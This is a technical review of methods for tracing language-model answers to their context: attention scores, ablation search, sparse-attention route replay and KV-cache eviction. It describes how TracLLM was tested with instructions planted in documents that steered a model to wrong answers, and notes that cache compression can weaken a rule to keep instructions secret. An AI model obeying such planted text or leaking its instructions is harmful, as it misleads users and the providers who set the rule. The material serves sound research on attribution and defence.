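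In 94 to 100% of prompts, the best path for the token that held the answer was a single jump to the answer position. In the Qwen3 models, 87% of the jumps on the lookup tasks happened at one layer, the 20th of 28 in the smaller models and the 25th of 36 in the larger. This fits the earlier evidence on retrieval heads, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has blocked attention at that layer to see whether the model still answers correctly.

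### Learning which heads to use

RIFT averages over heads before it does anything else. If only a few percent of heads copy facts from the context, the average dilutes them with hundreds of heads that do other things. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the heads separate and learn how much to trust each one. They call the method AT2. It scores a source, which can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, by

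score = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + θₘAₘ

where Aₕ is the total weight that head h gives the tokens of the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and so needs 1,024 coefficients. A coefficient can be negative, so AT2, unlike RIFT, can mark a source that lowers the model's confidence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from ablations. They ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 training examples, each time blocking a random half of the sources, on average, in every layer and head. They started with equal coefficients, which amounts to average attention, and adjusted them so that the summed scores of the sources still visible tracked the probability of the original response as closely as possible. The same coefficients then work for any new prompt to that model.

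In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of a football game and stated the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the lengths of all three of his field goals, while other heads put more weight on words unrelated to the question. Averaging the weights over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, whereas AT2 picked out the relevant words.

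Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 by removing the five sources with the highest scores and measuring how much the log-probability of the response fell. They also blocked random sets of sources and checked whether the scores ranked the sets by their actual effect. The tests covered news summaries, question answering, and the reasoning a model writes before it responds. AT2 beat average attention and a gradient method throughout. Average attention did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite, an earlier method from the same group that fits a separate linear model to each response using dozens or hundreds of fresh ablations. AT2 also did about equally well whether it was trained on examples from the task at hand or from a general collection of user requests.

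Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per response for similar quality, so AT2 takes less total compute after about 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of one run, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights.

These results are good evidence that the right combination of heads predicts the effect of removing sources. They support weaker claims about individual heads. A head with a high coefficient is a useful predictor, but the response may not depend on it, which masking the head would test. The tests also used the same kind of blocking as the training, so it is unclear how well AT2 would predict the effect of an edit such as changing "ninety" to "sixty".

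Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. First, AT2 adds up the scores of separate sources, so it misses interactions between them, such as when the contract states a notice period twice. Second, the model uses attention to predict the whole range of likely next words. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, and the weights don't show which evidence favored the word it wrote.

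### Searching long documents by ablation

The contexts in these tests were fairly short. Even the Wikipedia articles in the long-context question set had at most 20,000 characters, or perhaps 5,000 tokens. For longer documents, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses direct ablation instead of attention weights and reduces the computation by searching in groups.

The method cuts a document into 100-word passages and searches for the five that contributed most to the output. An 18,400-word story has 184 passages, which the method first divides into eight groups of 23. It scores each group, keeps the best five, cuts each in half and scores the ten halves. After about six rounds, each remaining group is a single passage.

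Wang and colleagues run this search three times, scoring each group once by showing the model only that group, once by removing only that group, and once by estimating the group's Shapley value. Each run ends with five passages and their scores, and a passage's final score is its highest from any run. To estimate the Shapley value, they add the groups to the prompt one by one in a random order, record how much each addition raises the probability of the output, and repeat this with other orders. The usual estimate averages all the increases, but Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20%, because a passage that completes an argument raises the probability only if the other half of the argument is already in the prompt.

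They planted an instruction five times in each document, telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give a particular wrong answer, so they knew in advance which passages each method should pick. The table shows what fraction of the five passages each method picked contained planted text, and how long each method took per output.

| Method | Wikipedia questions (11,200 words) | Seconds | Stories (18,400 words) | Seconds |
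| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192 | 0.21 | 464 |
| Show one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.71 | 1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.78 | 648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.96 | 645 |

Removing one passage at a time, the most obvious test of reliance, did worse than almost every other method. Any one of the five copies was enough to produce the wrong answer, so removing one left four that could still produce it. The contract that states its notice period twice has the same redundancy problem.

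Showing the model one passage at a time tests whether each passage is enough on its own to produce the output. In this experiment, it did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, but it fails when the output depends on two passages together. In another experiment, one planted passage gave Bob's favorite phrase and another contained an instruction to output Bob's favorite phrase. Showing single passages to GPT-4o-mini found 14% of these passages, while TracLLM found 95%. Estimating Shapley values more thoroughly, with 20 random orders, matched TracLLM's accuracy on the stories but took 4,280 seconds per output.

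Wang and colleagues also tested whether the passages TracLLM picked were necessary for the model to give the wrong answer. With three copies planted, the model gave the wrong answer in 77 to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. After they removed the five passages TracLLM had picked, it did so in at most 3%.

Planted instructions are easy to detect because they are written only to change the output. A clause that changes an answer from "sixty" to "ninety" would have a smaller effect, and the method might miss it. Still, these tests used much longer documents than the tests of RIFT and AT2. TracLLM took about seven to eleven minutes per answer on the two sets in the table.

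### When the model already knows the answer

All of these tests treat the effect of changing the text as the ground truth and grade a score by how well it matches that effect. The effect can mislead if the model already learned the answer in training, as it may have with the capital of France. Deleting the passage that gives the answer then changes the output little, even if the model attended strongly to it.

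Attention scores should err in the opposite direction in such cases. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a small set of heads whose attention indicates the source of an answer when the model copies it from the context, and reports that a single one of these heads is enough for accurate attribution. But the same heads still attended strongly to the answer in the context when the model was answering from memory, so a score based on them would attribute the output to a source it didn't depend on. AT2 is open to the same error, because its coefficients are fixed for each model and can't adjust to whether the model knows a particular fact.

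Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the problem by further training three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity texts, which let them control what the models knew. They then posed 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from texts the models had never been trained on. They scored the passages with four methods designed to estimate how much a passage contributes to the response, including TracLLM and ContextCite. None of the four used attention weights as scores.

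The extra training changed the rankings a great deal. Agreement between each method's rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top ranks and where 1 means identical rankings. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since ContextCite samples its ablations at random. The three methods that work from the probability of the response gave lower scores after the training. Trinh and colleagues then used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training texts. The best guess was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

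They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, arguing that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model also knows its content. That depends on what a score should measure. If a model relies on a passage only to the extent that removing the passage would change the output, then a passage that the extra training made redundant should lose its score, and an unchanged ranking would be wrong. The coin-toss result has a similar weakness as evidence of a failure, because the labels record where each passage came from, not whether the model used the passage or its memory for a given question.

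Trinh and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model could do without it, and that the score doesn't distinguish between the two. They also point out that the usual tests can't expose this problem because those tests also remove text. On questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite got 0.97 out of 1 in one test of whether its scores predicted the effects of ablations, but its rankings on the cybersecurity questions were unstable.

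Their results also include passages that were sufficient but not necessary. Qwen3-32B got the whole benefit of the full context from just the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest. Removing those three from the full context lost only 44% of that benefit, so the other passages held much of the same information.

Replacing a fact can show whether a model uses the context even when deleting the fact wouldn't change the answer. Basu and colleagues edited a passage to place the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, so a model that used the passage would answer "New York" and one that ignored it would answer "Seattle". Jin and colleagues' lookup tasks prevent models from answering from memory, because a model can't have learned in training that "river" goes with M. Models may have learned some of the answers to their Wikipedia questions, however. Private contracts reduce this risk,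 but a model could still guess "thirty days" from other contracts it has seen. If the guess was right, deleting the clause wouldn't change the answer.

### Keeping the same amount of text

A test can also mislead when it lets one method keep more text than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in a pair of existing measures. The one that tests sufficiency uses each word's score as the probability of keeping that word, then checks how close the model's output stays to the original. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, so the output stays closer whether or not the high scores went to the words the model relies on.

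On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 on this measure, while last-layer attention kept about 17 words and got 0.052. Random scores therefore looked about two and a half times as faithful as attention.

The remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 and leaves their order unchanged. Huang and Chan did this for targets from 5% to 95% of the words and averaged the results, using five datasets and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

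With the amount of text held constant, last-layer attention beat random scores on sufficiency, by 0.461 to 0.365 for one model and 0.493 to 0.427 for the other. It came close to the best methods, which reached 0.467 and 0.505. On the matching necessity test, which removes high-scoring words, it did no better than random (0.507 against 0.499, and 0.768 against 0.779). Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention-like weights with value vectors and gradients, had the best average on that test. Raw weights leave out the value vectors, which mattered most in the contract example.

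Most methods, including those based on gradients, beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed the surrounding text or whether the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt explanations that highlight a few words in a long document.

The RIFT tests avoid this flaw because they replace one token at a time. One of the two AT2 tests may have it, because it removes the five sentences with the highest scores. AT2 scores a sentence by adding up the weights of all its words, so long sentences can score higher simply because they are long, and removing them also takes out more text. The other AT2 test avoids this problem by blocking the same random sentences for every method.

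### Raw weights, strong paths and learned heads

Averaging raw attention weights over heads and layers predicted tokens' effects very poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, and rollout, which combines all the layers, tracked position more than content. Jin and colleagues got better results from a simpler method, scoring each token by the strongest weight that the answer position gave it in any layer, still averaged over heads. This score's correlation with the effect of replacement was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6, while rollout's never exceeded 0.37. So most of RIFT's advantage over rollout comes from looking for one strong connection, and the path adds a modest amount. Jin and colleagues ran this comparison after their main test, so it is slightly weaker evidence.

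RIFT and AT2 have not been compared directly. Jin and colleagues left out learned methods because those require more setup. AT2 has been tested more broadly, on responses of several sentences and texts of several thousand tokens, and its learned coefficients address a weakness of averaging. It looks like the better choice for attributing thousands of responses from the same model. For a one-word answer copied from a short passage, the strongest single path does nearly as well as a second replacement experiment and needs no training.

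Neither has passed a test at 100,000 tokens, and a high score from either could still mark a passage that the model attended to but that didn't affect its answer. For the contract, it would be sensible to use the scores to pick perhaps ten passages and edit the notice period in them one at a time, which takes ten runs of the model instead of one per word. If no single edit changes the answer, the next step is to edit all ten together, in case the contract gives the period more than once.

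## Forcing a sparse model to read other blocks

An experimenter can also test a sparse model by overriding its selector and choosing which blocks it reads. Ren and colleagues used this method to examine whether discarding blocks changes how much a passage influences the answer. They were concerned that a selector could increase the influence of misleading passages and reduce that of correct ones, and that no one would notice because the two shifts cancel out in average accuracy.

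Ren, Sun, Yi and Yang, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the University of Maryland, released their work as a preprint in August 2026. They say it benefited from Agon, an autonomous research system they had described in an earlier paper with other colleagues, but they don't say what Agon did. Its involvement is no reason to dismiss the results, but the text needs checking against the tables because the two sometimes disagree.

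### How the selector picks blocks

The first experiment uses the selector from *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (BSFA; Ohayon, Lamprecht and colleagues, 2025). Unlike selectors that score only a summary of each block, BSFA computes the exact score of every query–key pair and saves work only in loading and averaging the values.

BSFA handles attention in tiles of 128 queries by 64 keys and compares the highest of the 8,192 scores in each tile with a threshold. If that score is below the threshold, BSFA leaves that block of keys out of the softmax and doesn't load its values. Each layer, head and query position has its own threshold, which Ohayon and colleagues set in advance on 16 sample prompts so that roughly a fixed number of blocks pass. The block that contains the queries always passes. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, BSFA made Llama-3.1-8B up to 1.13 times as fast and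 lowered its accuracy by 1.1%.

Because BSFA uses exact scores, it can't miss a token with a very high score. But the highest score in a block is not the block's attention mass. If all 64 keys in a block score 2 for a given query, their exponentials add up to about 473. If one key in another block scores 5 for the same query and the other 63 score 0, the sum is about 211. The first block has more than twice the mass, but a threshold of 3 would keep only the second. The rule also ignores the value vectors.

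### Recording and replaying a route

Ren and colleagues first ran the model normally and recorded its route, the blocks that the selector kept. They then reran the same prompt with the recorded route imposed as a mask. This identity replay should give the same answer as the normal run. If it doesn't, the recording or the masking disturbs the model.

Next they forced the model to read a route with the correct evidence, and in a separate run a route with wrong evidence. For each run they measured the margin

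M = log p(wrong answer) − log p(correct answer)

which has the opposite sign to the margin in the contract example. The outcome is the gap between the two runs:

gap = M(wrong route) − M(correct route)

For example, the contract might have a current clause with a ninety-day notice period and an outdated one with a sixty-day period. M might be −2.0 when the current clause is visible and −0.5 when the outdated one is, a gap of 1.5. A positive gap means the model leans further towards the wrong answer when it reads the wrong evidence than when it reads the correct evidence.

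The two runs share the same words, parameters and code, and differ only in which blocks are visible. According to the appendix, the models ran on a plain implementation of attention, so the experiment seems to test how BSFA chooses blocks, not its fast code.

### Sixteen comparisons

The experiment covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two tasks. In SCBench-KV, the model retrieves the value for a given key in the context. In SciFact, it judges whether scientific evidence supports or refutes a claim. The selector discarded a quarter or half of the blocks (c = 0.25 or 0.50). Each comparison used 58 to 100 questions, all of which the model already answered correctly. The table shows the mean gap, with parentheses where the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

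| Model | SCBench-KV, c = 0.25 | SCBench-KV, c = 0.50 | SciFact, c = 0.25 | SciFact, c = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | (0.005) | 0.068 | 0.638 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.074 | (−0.136) | (−0.079) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.112 | 0.128 | 1.550 | 1.827 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.087 | 0.047 | 2.078 | 1.635 |

Thirteen of the 16 gaps are significantly positive, ranging from 0.022 to 2.078, and none is significantly negative. Identity replay never changed a predicted label. If the forced routes made no difference, only about one interval in 16 would exclude zero, in either direction, so the overall result is not due to chance. However, the 16 comparisons are not independent, because they come from eight pairs of model and task, each tested at two ratios, probably on the same questions.

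The gaps vary widely in size. A gap of g multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by e^g, so a gap of 2.078 multiplies those odds by about eight, while a gap of 0.022 raises them by 2%. The largest gap on SCBench-KV raises them by only 14%.

The small gaps on SCBench-KV are odd. A model can hardly match an arbitrary key to its value without reading the pair. If the wrong route had hidden the pair, the correct answer should have lost most of its advantage, normally a drop of several logits. At these ratios the model still reads at least half of the blocks, so the information may have reached the answer another way, for example through later tokens that had copied the pair and stayed visible. If so, the experiment understates how much the answers depend on the evidence.

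Mistral showed no detectable effect on SciFact. The gaps were slightly negative at both ratios, with intervals of −0.304 to 0.033 and −0.260 to 0.098, which rule out effects close to those in the other three models. The replay did move Mistral's margin on SCBench-KV, so a fault in the masking is unlikely to explain this. Mistral may judge scientific claims largely from what it learned in training, so that the visible passage matters little. Or wrong evidence may have pulled it towards the wrong answer on some claims and away from it on others, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. Ren and colleagues report only averages for this arm, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

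### Margins and decisions

In the abstract, Ren and colleagues write that route replay "changes output decisions in 13 of 16 cells", but their tables show only changes in a margin for those 13. They counted label flips only under identity replay, and found none. Their list of contributions describes the result more accurately, as a change in output margins.

A margin can move a long way without changing the answer. In the contract example it rose from −2.0 to −0.5, and the model answered "ninety" both times. Since the model normally answered every test question correctly, the wrong route had to push the margin past zero to change a decision. On SCBench-KV, a shift of 0.128 could change only near ties. An answer that the model prefers by 60% to 40% has a margin of −0.41 and would not change. On SciFact, a shift of 2.078 would flip any answer that was less than eight times as likely as its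 rival, so some of the Qwen models' decisions probably did change. *KVDiagnosis* (2026) is a benchmark of changed decisions. It contains questions that a model answers correctly with its full KV cache but wrongly after compression, with logits and attention recorded for both runs.

The gap also combines the effect of showing the model the wrong evidence with the effect of hiding the correct evidence. A route that includes neither clause would separate the two. In the contract example, a margin of −0.5 on that route would mean that the outdated clause had no effect and the whole gap came from hiding the current one. A margin of −2.0 would mean that hiding the current clause had no effect and the whole gap came from the outdated one. The route-replay experiment doesn't include such a route.

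More importantly, forced routes show that a model uses the evidence it is shown, but not which evidence its own selector would have given it. If the selector always kept both clauses, the wrong route would never occur in normal use. Ren and colleagues recorded the natural routes in this experiment but did not report the margins under them alongside those under the forced routes.

This experiment also lacks a dense comparison. Swapping the evidence a dense model reads would also change its margin, so a positive gap doesn't show that discarding blocks changed any passage's influence. Ren and colleagues address this elsewhere in the preprint with matched text cards and a dense baseline. They don't state how long the prompts are, so it is unclear whether the result applies to contexts of 100,000 tokens.

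### Two ways to shrink the cache

The same preprint includes a test with a different mechanism, in which the model processes the whole prompt and then evicts individual tokens from its KV cache, using either SnapKV or Expected Attention. This test does compare each compressed run with a dense one.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *SnapKV* that the last few tokens of a prompt attend to much the same earlier tokens as the answer will. In each head, their method adds up the attention weights that these last tokens give to every earlier token. It then smooths the totals so that a token with high-scoring neighbors also scores well, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens along with the last few. Without the smoothing, a model might keep only the country code of a phone number and make up the rest. In one needle test, SnapKV kept 1,024 tokens out of as many as 380,000, and accuracy dropped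 only slightly once the prompt exceeded 140,000 tokens.

The vote imperfectly predicts which tokens the model will attend to while answering. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) replays the queries from real answers against a SnapKV cache of 128 tokens per head. The evicted tokens would have received 16.7% of the attention on average, with a median of 9.4%. In the worst tenth of cases, they would have received at least 43%.

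SnapKV also depends on the final window containing the question. Li and colleagues themselves found that different instructions about the same document led the model to select different tokens. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, designed their method for cases where the question is still unknown. It assumes that future queries follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and covariance Σ, both estimated from the model's own activations. The expected exponential of token i's score is then

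zᵢ = exp(μ · kᵢ / √d + kᵢᵀΣkᵢ / 2d)

The first term measures how well the key matches an average query. The second is larger for keys that point in directions where queries vary a lot, because some of those queries will match them very well. Dividing each zᵢ by their sum gives an expected weight. The method adds a small constant (usually 0.02) to this weight, multiplies the result by the length of the token's value vector, and evicts the tokens with the lowest products.

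Including the value vector can change which tokens are kept. In the contract example, "ninety" had a weight of 0.05 and the line break 0.70. If the lengths of the value vectors were proportional to the tokens' contributions, "ninety" would score (0.05 + 0.02) × 8.0 = 0.56 and the line break (0.70 + 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.07. Expected Attention would keep "ninety", while a ranking by attention weight would drop it first. But the score uses only the vector's length, not its direction, so a token that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can score as highly as a token that pushes it towards the right answer.

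### How often misleading passages win

Ren and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B with 100 SciFact claims that the models answered correctly. They added misleading passages and compared how often these misled the models with a compressed cache and with the full one. The table gives the change in percentage points. The last column is a separate result from Devoto and colleagues, the average RULER score of Qwen3-8B at 16,000 tokens when the method had no access to the question. The full-cache score was 92.9.

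| Method | c | Change in misleading wins, Qwen2.5-7B | Change in misleading wins, Qwen3-8B | RULER score, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected Attention | 0.25 | −1.41 | −12.56 | 93.2 |
| Expected Attention | 0.50 | −1.22 | −16.44 | 92.7 |
| SnapKV | 0.25 | −1.15 | −10.00 | 81.5 |
| SnapKV | 0.50 | −1.44 | −10.81 | 62.8 |

All eight changes are negative, and every confidence interval lies below zero. Compression made the models harder to mislead, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues feared. They describe this as converging with route replay, but the two experiments agree only in that both interventions changed the models' behavior. In route replay, a model followed wrong evidence when forced to read it, while in the eviction test, models followed wrong evidence less often after part of the cache was removed.

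A model that lost track of the context would also be harder to mislead, but the RULER scores suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Expected Attention barely affected Qwen3-8B's scores at these ratios, yet it reduced misleading wins more than SnapKV, which lowered the scores by up to 30 points. The comparison is loose because the two columns come from different tasks, and Ren and colleagues don't say whether SnapKV had access to the claim before it evicted anything.

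Other omissions make the size of the effect hard to judge. Ren and colleagues give only the change in the rate, so a fall of 16 points could mean that the models went from following misleading passages often to sometimes, or from sometimes to almost never. They don't report how many questions the compressed models still answered correctly without a misleading passage. They also don't define the rate precisely. The reported changes are not all whole percentage points, as they would be with one yes-or-no outcome for each of the 100 claims, so each claim must have contributed several trials or a graded score.

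The tenfold difference between the two models may exist because Qwen2.5 was rarely misled to begin with, so its rate had little room to fall. The route-replay results don't predict the difference, since forced evidence moved the two models' margins by similar amounts on SciFact.

### Less distraction

Evicting tokens can improve an answer. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Each Token Count*, trace this to what they call attention dilution, the share of a head's attention that goes to irrelevant tokens. Suppose that there are U useful tokens, and that D irrelevant ones score at most Δ points below the best useful one. Then the dilution is at least

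e^(−Δ) (D/U) / (1 + e^(−Δ) (D/U))

With one useful token and 1,000 irrelevant ones that each score 4 points lower, the irrelevant tokens together take about 95% of the attention, though each gets very little. If an eviction method keeps the useful token and removes nine tenths of the irrelevant tokens' weight, the useful token's share rises from about 5% to 35%. If the method is more likely to drop useful tokens than irrelevant ones, the irrelevant tokens' share grows instead.

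Bui and colleagues trained small networks to predict how long each cache entry will stay useful, leaving the model's own parameters frozen. On image and video reasoning with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, their method averaged 103.7% of the full-cache score with a budget of 512 entries per head, while SnapKV reached 52.6% with the same budget. Because the trained networks affect the model only by choosing which entries to drop, the gain must come from dropping them. Testing whether less dilution explains the gain would require measuring the attention on useful tokens in those tasks. *PAGE* (2026) reports that the gain grows with the room for improvement on tasks where attention is spread out, but stays near zero on one version of the needle test.

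Dilution could explain part of the fall in misleading wins if the evicted tokens had been drawing attention away from the correct evidence. It explains less well why the misleading passage in particular would lose. That passage is about the same claim as the correct evidence, so any selector based on relevance should score it well too, and should keep both passages or neither.

Compression doesn't always favor correct evidence. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) describes a search for inputs that break FastKVZip, a method that compresses the cache up to fourfold with little loss on standard tests. The search found that FastKVZip fails badly on prompts with two ledgers, a current one in the middle and an outdated one at the end, with each outdated entry marked as stale. A plausible reason is that the compressed cache keeps the entries but loses the stale markers, though the failure doesn't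 prove this. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) describes a similar problem with instructions, which degrade at different rates. Compression can weaken a provider's rule to keep the other instructions secret while leaving the model able to repeat them. In the contract, the equivalent would be a cache that keeps "sixty" and drops the words "this clause no longer applies".

### Evicted, unreachable or unused

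A token can fail to affect the answer because it is no longer in the cache, no head can attend to it, or the model attends to it but doesn't use it. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*. They scored tokens with Expected Attention and discarded between 10% and 90% of the cache in five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions about synthetic passages of about 30 to 1,100 words.

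Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' main measure, the Global Eviction Ratio, is the fraction of the answer's tokens in the passage that every head has evicted. If an answer has four tokens and one of them is gone from all heads, the ratio is 0.25. They found that hallucinations rose sharply once about 90% of the cache was evicted, and that the hallucination rate correlated strongly with this ratio.

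If the same holds for SciFact, the misleading passages in the eviction test were probably still in the cache. Ren and colleagues discarded at most half of the cache, far less than the 90% at which answers disappeared from all heads at once. The passages would then have lost influence because they remained in fewer heads, or because they competed for attention with a different set of tokens.

The correlation is weak evidence of causation. Discarding more of the cache raises the ratio but also damages the model in many other ways, so the correlation would appear even if the missing answer tokens were not to blame. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also argue that information can survive without being used, because a simple classifier could often still predict something about the answer from the model's internal vectors when the model hallucinated. But the classifier predicted only the type of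 answer, such as a person or a place, so this result doesn't show that the vectors still contained the answer itself.

On questions whose correct answer was "I don't know", Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score fell from 78.89 to 52.00 when the model saw the list of questions before eviction. They attribute the drop to eviction that favored the expected questions, but both scores come from runs that discarded nothing, so showing the questions early must have caused it.

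A direct test would evict only the answer's tokens from every head and keep the rest of the cache. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues prove that erasing those tokens removes the evidence only if no remaining token already contains a copy of it. The model reads the whole prompt before the eviction, so it could already have made such copies. If it still answered correctly, it would not have needed the evicted tokens at that stage, even though the answer had come from them.

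## Matched text cards with a dense baseline

In the main experiment of their preprint, a "dense-calibrated audit", Ren and colleagues supply the dense comparison that route replay lacked. They plant short texts, or cards, in a prompt and measure how far one card shifts the answer under sparse attention, then subtract the shift measured under dense attention.

The audit covers Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the two tasks from the route replay: looking up a key's value (SCBench-KV) and judging a scientific claim (SciFact). SCBench-KV comes from *SCBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), and SciFact's roughly 1,400 expert-written claims come from *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020).

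### Three cards that differ in one token

Each card is 128 tokens long. The filler card repeats a single whitespace token, such as a tab. The correct card is the same except at one position near the middle, where it has the one-token label of the correct answer. The wrong card has the label of a chosen wrong answer at that position. Any two cards differ in only one token, so a difference in their effects cannot come from length or padding.

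All three cards appear in every prompt. A card might have more influence just because it sits closer to the question, so Ren and colleagues run all six possible orders, which puts each card in each position twice. They also rotate the labels, because if a model tends to answer "A" whatever the question, a wrong card marked "A" would look more persuasive than one marked "B". SCBench-KV has four labels and SciFact two, and each candidate answer takes each label once over the rotation.

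### Admitting one card at a time

In the sparse half of the audit, the experimenters first do a normal run and record which blocks the selector keeps for the last token of the prompt, in each layer and head. If the selector keeps K blocks, they build a shared core of K − 1 blocks. The core contains the fixed parts of the prompt and the question, and whitespace blocks fill the remaining places. It cannot contain any of the cards.

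They then add one more block to the core: the correct card, the wrong card, the filler card, or a second filler card that serves as a neutral control. This gives four routes of equal size that differ only in the last block. Equal size matters because the softmax spreads its weight over whatever is visible. Each route gets its own full run of the model, so no stored keys or values carry over between routes.

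The margin M is again the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one. The main contrast is

H₃ = M(wrong card admitted) − M(filler card admitted)

H₃ measures how far a single wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Two other contrasts compare the wrong card with the correct card (H₁) and with the neutral control (H₂). Each compression ratio uses 64 questions and three random seeds for building the core. On SCBench-KV, this gives 4 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 288 forced runs per question. Ren and colleagues average these runs before computing confidence intervals over questions.

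### Dense models also favor what they have seen

A positive H₃ would not show that sparse attention had any effect, because dense models also favor tokens that have appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this tendency contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They tested factual questions with and without a short context in front. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, tokens from the context had higher logits with the context than without it, whether the context was a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word. These tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could raise those probabilities by a factor of 10 to 100.

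For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B about capital cities after a sentence that named a different capital. The sentence raised the logit of that other capital from 8.75 to 12.99, and the logit of the right answer from 19.51 to 20.68. The right answer's lead therefore shrank by 3.07, even though the model attended to the full context. If they had tested only a sparse model, they could have mistaken that shift for an effect of the selector.

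A small share of the heads seems to account for much of this effect. When Niu and colleagues zeroed 36 of the model's 1,024 heads, the sentence raised the other capital's logit only from 7.87 to 8.01. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models, including Qwen3 models. In six models where Liu and Chu looked for the responsible heads, including a sentence in the prompt raised that sentence's log-probability by an average of 2.02 per token. Masking a shared set of 2 to 4% of the heads reduced this increase to 1.11, while masking the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

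The baseline has to come from the same model as the sparse measurement, because entrainment varies with model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, and the boost to a word from a false claim about the question fell from 9.69 to 2.30. These models all used dense attention, and the paper leaves open how sparse attention would change the pattern.

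The audit's cards resemble the random-word condition. Each card is one label in the middle of 127 whitespace tokens and contains no evidence. A model that moves towards the label is copying it, or perhaps using it as a hint. The cards therefore test whether sparse attention changes entrainment, which is a narrower question than whether it changes the influence of evidence.

### Subtracting the dense effect

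Under dense attention there is no route to vary, so the dense half of the audit edits the text instead. It keeps all three cards visible and replaces the label on the wrong card with whitespace. The dense H₃ is the margin before this edit minus the margin after it. The audit's main result is the difference

Δ = H₃(sparse) − H₃(dense)

A positive Δ means that the wrong label has more influence under sparse attention, and a negative Δ means that it has less.

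Ren and colleagues report the dense and sparse values of H₃ separately for only one case, Qwen3-8B on SCBench-KV with a quarter of the blocks discarded (c = 0.25). The dense H₃ is 4.48, so the wrong label multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by e^4.48, or about 88. The sparse H₃ is 4.09, a factor of about 60. A single label in a card of whitespace has a large effect under both dense and sparse attention, but sparse attention reduces the factor by about a third.

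The difference between these two figures is −0.39, but Δ is −0.31 for the same case in the results table. The two would agree if they were averaged over the same 64 questions, so the figures must come from different sets of runs or different software settings. The discrepancy is modest, since −0.39 lies inside the reported interval of −0.41 to −0.22, but it is about a quarter of the estimate.

### Three compression ratios

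The table shows Δ for each model and task as the selector discards more blocks. Parentheses mark estimates whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model and task | c = 0.25 | c = 0.50 | c = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, SCBench-KV | −0.31 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SCBench-KV | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciFact | 0.19 | (0.08) | (−0.08) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciFact | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

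For Llama, the wrong label had less influence under sparse attention than under dense attention at every ratio. The effect was reversed for Qwen3-8B on SCBench-KV, where, with three quarters of the blocks removed, the wrong label multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by a factor about 2.5 times as large as under dense attention.

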